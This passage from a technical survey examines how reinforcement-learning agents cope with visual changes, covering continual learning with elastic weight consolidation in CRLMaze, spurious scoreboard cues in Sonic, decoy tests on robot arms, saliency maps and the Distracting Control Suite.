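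Fast recovery does not show which part of the network was useful. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) recommend a stricter test, which freezes the layers that turn the image into features and trains only the layers after them. If the agent still learns faster than one starting from scratch, the features themselves must be useful. In their small maze, where the goal moved but the appearance stayed the same, the frozen features sped up learning only when several layers followed them; a single linear layer was not enough. This is another possible explanation for the 35% in Pong Soup, since retraining one output layer may be too little to make use of good features.

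*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) reports both the zero-shot score and the score after a fixed amount of extra training. It uses the variants that came on the original cartridges of three Atari games. Fine-tuning for 10 million steps, a twentieth of a full training run, helped in most variants. Most of the 72 variants change the rules or how objects move, so they are only indirect evidence about changes in appearance. In 22 of the 72, the aliens or bricks are also invisible, which takes away information.

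### A maze that changes three times

Hsu and colleagues, like Gamrian and Goldberg, tested how well agents learned the new version but not how much of their skill at the old one they lost. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues explain in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that work on transfer usually assumes a separate policy for each task. A continual learner has to keep using one policy through every change.

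Lomonaco, Culurciello and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments*, introduced CRLMaze, a test for agents that keep learning as their environment changes. It runs on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game *Doom*. The agent moves through a maze by turning left, turning right or going forward, and has no memory of earlier frames. It gains 100 points for each column it collects and must avoid flaming lanterns, which make it lose 200. It also gets 0.7 points for choosing to move forward, to encourage exploration.

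The maze comes in four scenarios, each with three maps:

- **Light** changes the illumination and how far the agent can see before everything turns black.
- **Texture** changes the walls.
- **Object** changes the shapes and colours of the objects.
- **All** combines the three.

The agent trains on the three maps in order, for 300 episodes each in Light and Texture and 500 each in Object and All. Lomonaco and colleagues describe three abrupt, equally spaced points of change, one for each map, so the agent faces two switches after its initial training. After the agent trains on each map, they test it for 100 episodes on every map, including those it has not seen yet. They repeat the whole sequence ten times for each strategy and scenario.

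They compared five training strategies:

- **Multienv** trains on all three maps at once. It avoids the problem of forgetting and serves as an upper limit.
- **CRL-Naive** simply carries on training, which is repeated fine-tuning.
- **CRL-Sup** protects important weights and is told when the map changes.
- **CRL-Static** protects weights at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed.
- **CRL-Unsup** protects weights when the average reward over the last 6 episodes falls far enough below the average over the last 50. Nobody tells it about the switches.

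### Elastic weight consolidation

The last three strategies protect weights by elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced. "Catastrophic forgetting" is the usual term for a network's abrupt loss of an old skill while it learns a new one. EWC works in four steps:

1. Train on the first map and store the final value of every weight, θ*ₖ.
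2. Estimate the importance of each weight, *F*ₖ. This is the Fisher information, the average of (∂ log π(*a* | *o*) ÷ ∂θₖ)² over the images and actions of the first map. It is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the agent's action probabilities.
3. Start training on the next map.
4. Add a penalty to the usual training loss for moving important weights:

loss = usual loss + (λ ÷ 2) × Σ *F*ₖ(θₖ − θ*ₖ)²

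Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. The factor λ sets the balance between keeping the old skill and learning the new one. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights have importances of 4 and 0.1. Moving the first weight 0.5 from its old value adds ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the penalty, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.0125. Training will therefore mostly change the second weight.

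In one of their first tests, they changed only the appearance of the images. They shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits into a fixed random order, which differed for each task, and kept the same ten answers. With EWC, the network learned new orders and still recognised the digits in the old ones. When all weights were held equally strongly to their old values, it could not learn the second order properly. For very different orders, the network used largely different weights in its early layers but shared the layers near the output, as one would hope when only the picture changes.

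They then had agents learn ten Atari games in turn and added up the human-normalised scores, capping each game's score at 1. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, so the agents never remembered how to play more than one game. With EWC they learned several, although these agents also had a module for recognising the current game and some weights reserved for each game.

The results depend on details that papers often leave out. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) tested several ways of computing *F* on a sequence of image-classification tasks. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.4% with a shortcut found in popular software libraries and 84.9% with the exact calculation. In a simpler test, the best λ differed by orders of magnitude depending on how *F* was computed, so copying λ from another paper may make EWC look weaker than it is.

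### One matrix, several results

These are the naive learner's average rewards in the All scenario.

| Trained through | Tested on map 1 | Tested on map 2 | Tested on map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 1,268 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Map 2 | −490 | 1,346 | −991 |
| Map 3 | −764 | −219 | 815 |

Lomonaco and colleagues summarise such a matrix with a metric called *A*, the average of the scores on the current map and all earlier ones:

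*A* = (1,268 − 490 + 1,346 − 764 − 219 + 815) ÷ 6 ≈ 326

The first column shows how much the agent forgets. Its score on map 1 falls from 1,268 to −490 after training on map 2, and to −764 after map 3, a loss of 2,032 points. Its score on map 2 falls by 1,565 after training on map 3. The cells above the diagonal are zero-shot results, where the agent fails completely. After training on map 1, its scores on maps 2 and 3 hardly vary between runs, with standard deviations of 1 and 0, which suggests that the game has a minimum score. If so, two agents could differ a lot in how badly they fail and still get the same score.

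*A* leaves out the zero-shot results and combines learning and forgetting in one number. An agent that reached only 326 on every map and forgot nothing would also have an *A* of 326. The metric counts map 1 three times and map 3 once, so it gives early success more weight. The finished agent averages −56 over the three maps (the bottom row), which makes it look much less capable than *A* does. *CORA* (2021), a platform for testing continual learners, reports forgetting and zero-shot transfer separately, and compares the zero-shot score with that of a random agent. Lomonaco and colleagues' matrices include no scores for a random agent, so they do not show whether −1,000 is worse than acting at random.

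Breaking *A* into its six parts shows where EWC helped.

| Trained through | Tested on | CRL-Naive | CRL-Sup (EWC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | Map 1 | 1,268 | 1,579 |
| Map 2 | Map 1 | −490 | 301 |
| Map 2 | Map 2 | 1,346 | 904 |
| Map 3 | Map 1 | −764 | −389 |
| Map 3 | Map 2 | −219 | −370 |
| Map 3 | Map 3 | 815 | 758 |
| *A* | | 326 | 464 |

After one switch, EWC preserved part of the agent's skill on map 1, but the agent learned less on map 2 as a result. Its lead of 791 points on map 1 is about three times the standard error. After the second switch, both agents had negative scores on both old maps. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the EWC agents trained with a learning rate more than twice as high. They were already 311 points ahead at the end of map 1, before EWC had any old skill to protect.

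*Continual World* (2021), a sequence of simulated robot tasks, shows a similar trade-off without a change of appearance. Forgetting on the first task was 0.86 with fine-tuning and 0.38 with EWC, but fine-tuning was best at using old skills to learn new tasks faster. PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task, had no measurable forgetting and sped up new learning almost as much as fine-tuning.

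### Was changing light really the hardest?

Across the four scenarios, the strategies had these values of *A*:

| Scenario | CRL-Naive | CRL-Sup | CRL-Static | CRL-Unsup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 124 | 182 | 217 | 132 |
| Texture | 500 | 574 | 487 | 576 |
| Object | 497 | 793 | 464 | 691 |
| All | 326 | 464 | 276 | 400 |
| Average | 362 | 503 | 361 | 449 |

CRL-Unsup got most of the benefit of knowing about the switches without being told about them. Protecting weights at fixed times was no better on average than not protecting them. All strategies performed much worse than training on every map at once.

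Agents scored lowest on Light with every strategy, although it looks like the mildest change. Lomonaco and colleagues explain that the light changes how far the agent can see, as well as multiplying all pixel values by a constant. Light is therefore not purely an appearance shift. An agent in a dark maze may not see a lantern until it is close, and robustness to brightness cannot recover the missing information.

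The matrices suggest a further reason, which has little to do with change. In Light, the naive learner scored only 93 on map 1 right after training there, and 144 on map 3, which it had never seen. It had barely learned the task by the first switch. This lowered *A*, which counts map 1 three times. Its forgetting of map 1 was 985 points, less than half the figure in All.

The lighting of map 1 also cannot explain the low score by itself. Each map in the All scenario combines the light, textures and objects of the corresponding maps in the other scenarios, and the naive learner reached 1,268 on All's first map. It trained on that map for 500 episodes instead of 300, with a higher learning rate. The Light scenario may therefore have seemed hardest partly because training was too short. A fair ranking would require training agents the same way in every scenario and reporting how well they learn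 each map on its own.

CRL-Static's lead in Light is also weak evidence. It scores 35 points more than CRL-Sup, but the standard error of that difference is about 46 if the six scores in *A* vary independently. The lead therefore gives little support to Lomonaco and colleagues' suggestion that protecting weights frequently may stabilise learning in difficult conditions.

The effect of continued training is clearer when the wall textures change. After training on map 1, the naive learner scored 877 on that map and 544 on map 2, whose walls were unfamiliar. When it then trained on map 2, its score on map 1 fell to −115. The further training had destroyed the policy's ability to handle both sets of walls fairly well.

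### Virtual and real drift

Whether an agent should remember everything depends on what has changed. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between virtual and real drift. In virtual drift, new kinds of input appear, but the right answers for the old ones stay the same. In real drift, the right answer for a familiar input changes. In the paper's example, a robot earns 10 points for touching a certain object. If someone adds a different-looking object that the robot should avoid, the drift is virtual. If touching the original object now brings a punishment, the drift is real.

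New wall textures are an example of virtual drift. The agent can keep everything it learned about grey walls while it learns about blue ones, so any forgetting is harmful. Real drift requires some forgetting, and Cossu and colleagues warn that methods such as EWC may then do harm, because they are designed to satisfy the old and new requirements together.

An appearance shift can also cause real drift, even though the game's rules stay the same. If a tester flips Pong vertically, the correct action for a frame with the ball above the paddle changes from "press up" to "press down". No policy that sees only the frame can play both versions well unless the score display or some other detail reveals the flip. The same problem could arise in the Object scenario if a new lantern resembled an old column, because the agent would have to unlearn its old response. Even without such a resemblance, a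 zero-shot agent can't know which of two new objects is worth points, so its score of −974 on the second Object map doesn't prove that its policy is bad.

### Continual learning in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on image recognition suggests that a change in visual style causes less forgetting than new categories do. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model to find the same six kinds of object in photographs, clip art, watercolours and comics in turn, and the model forgot less than when it had to learn new categories. The study's new method reached an average precision of 37.2% over the four styles, 2.6 points above GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. But this model only located objects in pictures, while the agents in CRLMaze had to act on what they saw. A few bad decisions in the maze can lead an agent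 into situations it has never practised.

Another common remedy is to store old experience and replay it. In *CRoSS* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, an agent learning a series of reaching movements forgot more slowly when it could store 10,000 or 20,000 experiences instead of 5,000, but its old skills still declined. The tasks changed in that test, so the forgetting may be worse than if only the appearance had changed. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) criticises methods like EWC for estimating importance for the network as a whole without measuring which categories are drifting in the new images.

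Much of the recent research on agents deals with a different problem, the loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test bed with more than 13 remedies. It measures signs of this loss, such as the share of dormant units, whose average activity is close to zero compared with the rest of their layer. It has one scenario in which only the visual features of a task change and another in which the task changes too, so researchers can study the two separately.

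*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) tests agents on changes of game and appearance together. Its agents cycle 20 times through four miniature Atari games, and the input channels swap places at random at every switch, which is rather like exchanging the colours of ball and paddle. Because the game changes too, readers cannot tell from the scores how much of the difficulty comes from the new appearance. In a second test, with eight arcade-style games, the proposed training method kept the agents able to learn and earned more reward than standard methods.

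## Which pixels the agent uses: the Sonic scoreboard and coloured objects beside a robot arm

When a new background or tint lowers an agent's score, researchers can't tell from the drop alone which feature the agent relies on, because the change alters thousands of pixels at once. To find out, they hide, add or alter one feature at a time and compare the scores.

### The Sonic scoreboard

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* begins with *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game in which a character runs through levels from left to right. The researchers rewarded agents for horizontal progress on 47 levels, stopped training at a reward of 5,000, and tested the agents on 11 unseen levels. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard, along with clouds and background textures. These maps show which parts of the image affect an agent's output, unlike those in the 2018 maze study, which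 showed only what stood out in the image.

The scoreboard is a spurious feature, like the score display in the 2018 maze. The same actions always have the same result in a given level, so an agent can use the timer as a cue for when to jump. It can use clouds the same way because they move backwards as the character moves forwards.

The researchers then trained agents that saw only the scoreboard, and these also reached a reward of 5,000. The scoreboard therefore contains enough information to do well on familiar levels, though this doesn't prove that an agent that sees the full picture uses it.

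Finally, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the NatureCNN network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with the IMPALA network. The standard deviation between training runs was 40. If each average came from three runs, the standard error of each difference would be about 33, so the gains of 89 and 120 points are probably not due to chance.

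This is the best evidence that the scoreboard did harm, but the harm was modest. Scores on unseen levels rose by about a tenth and stayed far below the 5,000 that agents reached in training. The agents could still use the clouds as cues. Unseen levels also have new layouts, so much of the shortfall may be unrelated to appearance.

### A model of the scoreboard problem

The researchers turned the Sonic example into a general model, in which the renderer combines two sets of features:

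*o* = *h*(*f*(*s*), *g*(*s*, θ))

Here *s* is the hidden state and θ is the level. The function *f* draws what looks the same in every level and matters to the task, such as the character and the enemies. The function *g* draws scenery that differs from level to level, and *h* combines the two. Because *g* also depends on *s*, the scenery tracks the agent's progress. The lines and rectangles that Gamrian and Goldberg added to Breakout were at most loosely connected with progress, so an agent had much less to exploit.

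A policy that ignores *g* gets the same score in every level, so the generalization gap depends on how much the policy uses *g*. A very small example shows why training allows the policy to use *g*.

Suppose the state is a single number *s*. The agent chooses an action *a*, the next state is *s* + *a*, and the penalty is ½(*s* + *a*)², so the best action is −*s*. The agent sees *x*, which equals *s* in every level, and *y*, which equals *s* in some levels and −*s* in others. It follows a linear policy, *a* = *k*₁*x* + *k*₂*y*. In a level where *y* = *s*, every policy with *k*₁ + *k*₂ = −1 is perfect, but these policies differ greatly in a level where *y* = −*s*.

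| *k*₁ | *k*₂ | Cost where *y* = *s* | Cost where *y* = −*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5*s*² |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 2*s*² |

Doing nothing has a cost of 0.5*s*², so in the new level the second policy is no better than doing nothing and the third is four times worse.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the cost. If all training takes place where *y* = *s*, the slope of the cost is the same for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. Weights that start at 0 and 0 end at −0.5 and −0.5, while weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at −0.3 and −0.7. Training arrives at the policy that ignores *y* only if *k*₁ starts exactly 1 below *k*₂. Once the cost reaches zero, the weights stop changing, even if the agent still uses *y*. Training on both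 kinds of level solves the problem, because only the weights −1 and 0 work in both.

The paper proves a general version for *n* relevant numbers, *p* irrelevant ones and *m* training levels. If all weights start at zero, the expected cost in new levels simplifies to:

*n*(1 + *nm* ÷ *p*) ÷ (2(*m* + 1)²)

With 10 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant numbers, doing nothing has a cost of 5. Training on one level lowers the cost to 1.26, and training on ten lowers it to 0.045. Random starting weights are much more harmful, because training never corrects the parts of them that make no difference in the training levels. If their standard deviation is 1, they add 50 to the expected cost after training on ten levels, ten times the cost of doing nothing.

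### More irrelevant inputs and larger networks

The researchers also tested a longer control task, in which each action affects all later states. By default, the agent saw 100 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant numbers. The generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant ones, so quadrupling that number would about double the gap. The gap does not grow this way in the one-step formula. The researchers suggest that the longer task's more complicated cost function leads training towards worse solutions.

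Overparametrization, giving a policy more weights than it needs, made the gap smaller. The researchers added linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix. The product of several matrices is a single matrix, so the added layers did not allow any new policy. But they changed which of the many equally good policies training arrived at, and the resulting policies had smaller weights overall.

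A related test measured how many levels image networks could memorise. The networks saw only the output of *g*, so an agent could do well only by memorising each level. NatureCNN, with about 600,000 weights, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, with 622,000, could memorise two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA, with 823,000, could not memorise two. On unseen levels of *CoinRun*, a platform game with computer-generated levels, the order was reversed and the larger IMPALA did best.

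The larger IMPALA also has more layers and more connections that skip over layers, so size alone does not explain this. Networks designed for image classification scored 9 or 10 on the *CoinRun* training levels but 3 to 6.5 on unseen ones.

### Coloured objects beside a robot arm

Unlike the Sonic experiment, which removed a cue, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) added decoys that shared some properties with the target in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. They trained agents to move a simulated robot arm to the target, a red sphere, using a 64 × 64 pixel camera image. Some agents also received readings of the positions, angles and speeds of the arm's joints.

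Half the agents trained in one plain scene. The other half trained with domain randomisation, which changed the colours and textures of the robot, table, floor and sky at every step but left the target alone. Dai and colleagues then tested all of them zero-shot in altered versions of the plain scene:

- A yellow sphere has the target's size and shape but a different colour. In a camera image, yellow is a mixture of red and green.
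- A blue sphere also has the target's size and shape but contains no red.
- A red cube has the target's colour and width but a different shape.
- Dim light changes the brightness of the whole image, including the target.
- Gaussian noise disturbs every pixel but leaves all objects in place.
- An invisible arm tests whether the agent uses the image to locate its own arm.

They used two arms: Fetch, which reached for targets on a table, and Jaco, which reached for targets in the space beside it. These are the success rates over five training runs, in per cent:

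| Arm, training and input | Plain scene | Yellow sphere | Blue sphere | Red cube | Dim light | Noise | Invisible arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, plain, camera only | 100 | 99 | 100 | 78 | 47 | 98 | 0 |
| Fetch, plain, with joint readings | 100 | 88 | 100 | 24 | 33 | 99 | 0 |
| Fetch, randomised, camera only | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 | 89 | 99 | 0 |
| Fetch, randomised, with joint readings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 97 | 2 |
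| Jaco, plain, camera only | 100 | 28 | 72 | 27 | 87 | 64 | 0 |
| Jaco, plain, with joint readings | 100 | 45 | 91 | 26 | 59 | 48 | 0 |
| Jaco, randomised, camera only | 65 | 64 | 65 | 64 | 47 | 58 | 1 |
| Jaco, randomised, with joint readings | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 44 | 90 | 92 |

The most informative comparison is between the yellow and blue spheres. The Jaco agents trained in the plain scene did far worse with the yellow sphere than with the blue one, and worse still with the red cube. Dai and colleagues conclude that these agents mainly looked for a large patch of red, which had worked in training, where there were no decoys. Nothing in training showed whether colour or shape defined the target, so the cube test is better evidence of what an agent had learned than of whether it had learned the wrong thing.

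With domain randomisation, other surfaces could be red too, and the decoys did much less harm. But this robustness was weaker than the table suggests. When Dai and colleagues tested the best agent of each kind with the decoy in nine positions, the randomised agents succeeded in only 41–50% of episodes with the red cube. They concluded that the decoy's position mattered little, because scores varied little between positions. However, those scores are so far below those in the table that the original position may have been unusually easy.

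Randomisation also failed to protect the Jaco agents from dim light, where they did worse than agents trained in the plain scene. It had never varied the lighting on the target. The randomised agents with only a camera succeeded almost every time in randomised scenes but only 65% of the time in the plain one, so they had overfitted to the randomised images. Their small drops with decoys are therefore weak evidence that they were reliable.

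### A misleading cue or an unfamiliar picture

The zeros for the invisible arm have several possible explanations. An agent with only a camera cannot tell where its arm is. Agents with joint readings have the information they need, and the randomised Jaco agents scored 92% with it. The other agents with joint readings may still have relied on seeing the arm. Or a scene without an arm may have been so unlike their training that their networks produced meaningless output. Dai and colleagues write that they cannot rule out this last explanation.

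The same objection applies to any test that alters an image without retraining the agent. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the effect of unfamiliarity can be. Its network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with a constant value. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

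Hooker and colleagues recommend removing a feature and then retraining. The black rectangle test in *Sonic* follows this recommendation, because agents saw the rectangle throughout training. But retraining produces a different agent, so the result shows how a feature affects learning and is only indirect evidence of what the original agent used. Removing one cue may also have little effect if another carries the same information, as the clouds in *Sonic* might.

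Remove-and-retrain tests can also mislead researchers who use them to judge saliency maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a map could often improve its score, even without any further information about the network, and that blurry maps tend to score better.

A matched control can separate the two explanations without retraining. The yellow and blue spheres were both new to Dai and colleagues' agents, yet the Jaco agents with only a camera and no randomisation did 44 points worse with the yellow sphere than with the blue one. Unfamiliarity alone does not easily explain that difference. The tests with dim light, noise and the invisible arm had no such control.

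Another solution is to combine familiar features in a new way. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes such a test for robots that follow instructions in words. Suppose that in training a red tray is always present when the robot is told to pick up a cup, and a blue tray when it is told to open a drawer. The tester then puts the blue tray in view and tells the robot to pick up the cup. If the robot opens the drawer, it has followed the tray instead of the instruction. The shortcut rate is the percentage of these test episodes in which the robot attempts the task that was paired with the tray in view. A general malfunction would lower the success rate without raising the shortcut rate.

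*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) applies the same idea to camera angles. It pairs each task with one angle in training, then changes the pairings in the test. With the new pairings, one of the models never completed the task it was given, and it scored 0.65 on a measure of how far it relied on the shortcut.

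Whether agents rely on an irrelevant cue also depends on how strongly it correlates with the task in training. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), some agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to use software tools picked up irrelevant cues in the wording of the request. These shortcuts largely disappeared when the correlation was below about 80%. The agents worked with text, so the threshold may be different for images.

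### What saliency maps can show

The Sonic maps used a method from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It blurs a small patch of a frame and measures how much the network's outputs change:

saliency = ½ × sum of (original output − output after blurring)²

The network has one output for each action and converts these outputs into probabilities. If blurring a patch changes the outputs from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 0, the patch's saliency is ½ × 1² = 0.5. Repeating this across the frame produces the saliency map.

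Greydanus and colleagues tested the saliency-map method by adding pixels to the top of Atari frames that encoded the action an expert agent would most probably choose. They trained agents to predict that action, while control agents saw random pixels in the same place. Both kinds of agent played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps clearly differed. When 31 students judged which agent had the more robust strategy, the share who chose the control agent rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

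Saliency maps cannot show what an agent uses a region for. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied an agent playing *Amidar*, a maze game in which the score display was often as salient as the player's own character. They reset the displayed score to zero every so often, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the display hardly changed. The display therefore influenced the agent's play, but the maps gave almost no indication of how much.

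Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence, and for one of those it was more saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest explanations, which researchers should then test by changing the game.

The robot-arm study supports this advice. Two kinds of Jaco agent trained in the plain scene lost more than 70 points when the red cube appeared, yet the map for one showed a lot of saliency on the cube and the map for the other very little. The saliency method can also confuse an agent. Dai and colleagues filled each patch from an average image instead of blurring it, because some agents mistook a blurred patch for the target.

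A tightly focused saliency map also doesn't mean that an agent will generalize well. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce observational overfitting by randomly swapping neighbouring features in a late layer of the network during training. This narrowed the gap between scores on training and unseen levels in 15 of the 16 Procgen games, by about 30% on average. Agents trained without the swapping also had focused saliency maps, but scored lower.

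### Too much information or too little

Even when a test identifies a misleading cue, it does not show where in the network the problem lies. The network may have failed to extract the right information, or it may have extracted it and then used it badly. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these cases by dividing the agent into a recognition part, which turns the image into features, and a decision part, which turns the features into actions. They compare three scores in the altered environment:

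recognition regret = score after retraining both parts − score after retraining only the decision part

decision regret = score after retraining only the decision part − score without retraining

High recognition regret means the features are under-specific. They leave out something the task requires, so no decision part can do well with them. High decision regret means the features are over-specific. They contain what the agent needs, but also irrelevant details that make the decision part treat a familiar situation as new.

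Hüyük and colleagues demonstrate this in a small maze where the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. In training, the key and door were red if the door was at the north end of a wall, green if it was in the centre, and blue if it was at the south end. In the test, they were always grey. One agent saw the full picture. For another, false doors in the same colour hid the true door's position, so that only the colour could guide it. A third saw every key and door as grey. On a scale where the largest possible loss is 1, the results were:

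| What the agent saw | Total regret in the test | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Colour but not the door's position | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Door's position but not the colour | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The first two agents would look almost equally bad in an ordinary zero-shot test. But retraining only the decision part would recover most of the loss for the agent that saw the full picture, because its features usually still included the door's position. The split may not hold for every training run, since both of that agent's averages had a spread of nearly 0.4.

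Their version of Pong is closer to the Sonic scoreboard. The game always unfolded the same way, and a bar at the top of the screen counted the frames. An agent that saw only the bar learned to play almost perfectly, but failed when the game began from a new position. Its total regret there was 0.954, of which 0.737 was recognition regret. An agent that saw the whole screen also did badly from the new position, with a total regret of 0.655, but its recognition regret was only 0.003, so it had extracted nearly everything it needed to play. By analogy, a Sonic agent that relies on the scoreboard may still recognise enemies and obstacles.

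Hüyük and colleagues tried to fix the agents' over-specific features in the maze by reducing the size of the recognition part's output, but the agents generalized no better overall. Decision regret fell, while recognition regret rose because the agents kept the colour of the key and door rather than the door's position.

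## Colour, background and camera changes combined: the Distracting Control Suite

Dai and colleagues changed their robot scene in one way at a time, but outside a laboratory a robot may face new colours, a moving background and a shifted camera all at once. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that applies these three changes separately or together. Combining them harmed agents' performance more than their separate effects would suggest.

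### Six tasks

Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, introduced the underlying tasks, which run on a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Stone and colleagues use six of them:

- **Ball in cup:** swing a ball on a string into a cup.
- **Cartpole:** push a cart back and forth to swing a pole upright and keep it there.
- **Cheetah:** run forwards on two legs.
- **Finger:** flick a hinged object so that it keeps spinning.
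- **Reacher:** move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, which has a new position in each episode.
- **Walker:** walk upright on two legs.

An episode lasts 1,000 simulator steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is 1,000.

The original tasks have one background, constant lighting and an unchanging camera view. Everything that changes in the image therefore matters to the task, and a high score doesn't show whether an agent can ignore irrelevant changes. Stone and colleagues alter the scene just before the simulator draws it, without changing the physics.

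### How one number scales each distraction

A difficulty setting, β, runs from 0 (no change) to 1. For colour, it limits how far each of the red, green and blue values can move from the original value, *x*:

starting value = a random number between *x* − β and *x* + β

If the red value of a robot's leg is normally 0.6 and β is 0.2, the episode starts with a red value anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. If the colours also change during the episode, each step adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03β, here 0.006, but the value stays within that range. *Segment to Focus* (2026) points out that the distractions affect more than the background, because every object changes colour, including the robot and the target.

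The camera can move around the scene by up to 90β degrees horizontally and vertically, and roll by the same amount. Its distance varies from 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β times the original. At β = 0.2, the camera can turn by up to 18 degrees in each direction and be up to 10% closer or 30% further away. It still points at the robot or its starting position. At β = 1, it can swing round by 90 degrees and show the walker end-on, with one leg hiding the other. Values of β near 1 may therefore break Irpan and Song's rule that the agent should get all the information it needs.

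For the background, Stone and colleagues replace the plain sky with videos from DAVIS, a collection of short clips of real scenes. They also make the floor partly or fully transparent in four of the tasks so that the video shows through. The usual measure of difficulty is the number of videos, up to 60. In one experiment, β instead sets how strongly the video shows:

background pixel = β × video pixel + (1 − β) × original pixel

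Each distraction has a static and a dynamic setting. In the static setting, an episode has one set of colours, one camera position and one still frame as its background. In the dynamic setting, the colours drift, the camera moves and the background is a video. When the video ends, it plays backwards to avoid a sudden cut. These changes are much smoother than the flickering tints in the 2018 maze.

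| Tier | Colour β | Camera β | Largest camera angle | Training videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9° | 4 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18° | 8 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.3 | 27° | 60 |

Stone and colleagues' paper defines only the easy and medium tiers. The hard tier comes from the code Google Research released, which sets β to 0.3 and puts no limit on the number of videos. Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021) report scores for this tier in *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*, using 60 videos for training and 30 others for testing. They presume Stone and colleagues left it out because the agents in that paper could not learn anything reasonable on it.

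Each tier contains more of the same three changes, so the tiers form a clearer scale than the noise and tints in the maze. The tier names reflect what agents could do at the time, because Stone and colleagues chose the easy and medium settings by trying them on the methods they were testing. The background videos are at full strength in every tier, and only their number increases, which does not always make the task harder.

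### Agents trained on clean images

Stone and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and QT-Opt. SAC trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how much reward they will bring. QT-Opt trains only a network that estimates reward. It chooses an action by sampling many candidates, keeping those with the highest estimates, and searching again near them.

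Each algorithm was tested alone and with two forms of random cropping, a type of data augmentation. RAD crops each training image once at random, while DrQ averages the value estimates over two random crops. Every agent trained for 500,000 steps, with five training runs per task and 100 test episodes. Even without distractions, cropping raised SAC's mean score from 265 to 836 with RAD and to 808 with DrQ.

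The first experiment was a zero-shot test with one distraction at a time. The best agents lost half their score at these settings:

| Distraction | β at which the score halves | What that setting allows |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.6 | A mid-range value of 0.5 can become anything from 0 to 1 |
| Camera | 0.2 | Angles of up to 18° |
| Background | Below 0.1 | The original background still makes up over 90% of the mixture |

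The distractions cannot be ranked by their β values alone, because colour changes and camera angles have no common unit. Still, a background video so faint that a person could easily overlook it halved the score. Whether the distractions were static or dynamic made no apparent difference.

The agents' tolerance of new colours may not carry over to other tasks, since Cherepanov and colleagues later measured much larger drops in performance from colour changes in their game.

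### Training with the distractions

The second experiment applied the distractions during training as well as testing, to measure whether an agent could learn to ignore them.

This training helped with camera changes and especially with backgrounds, but hardly at all with colour. At low settings, there was little room for improvement. For example, QT-Opt with RAD kept 97% of its clean score when colours drifted at β = 0.1, and 91% at β = 0.2.

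As the number of training videos increased, scores on those videos fell because the agent had more backgrounds to handle. Scores on 30 unseen videos rose at first, then levelled off. A tier with more videos is therefore harder to learn but can prepare an agent better for a new background.

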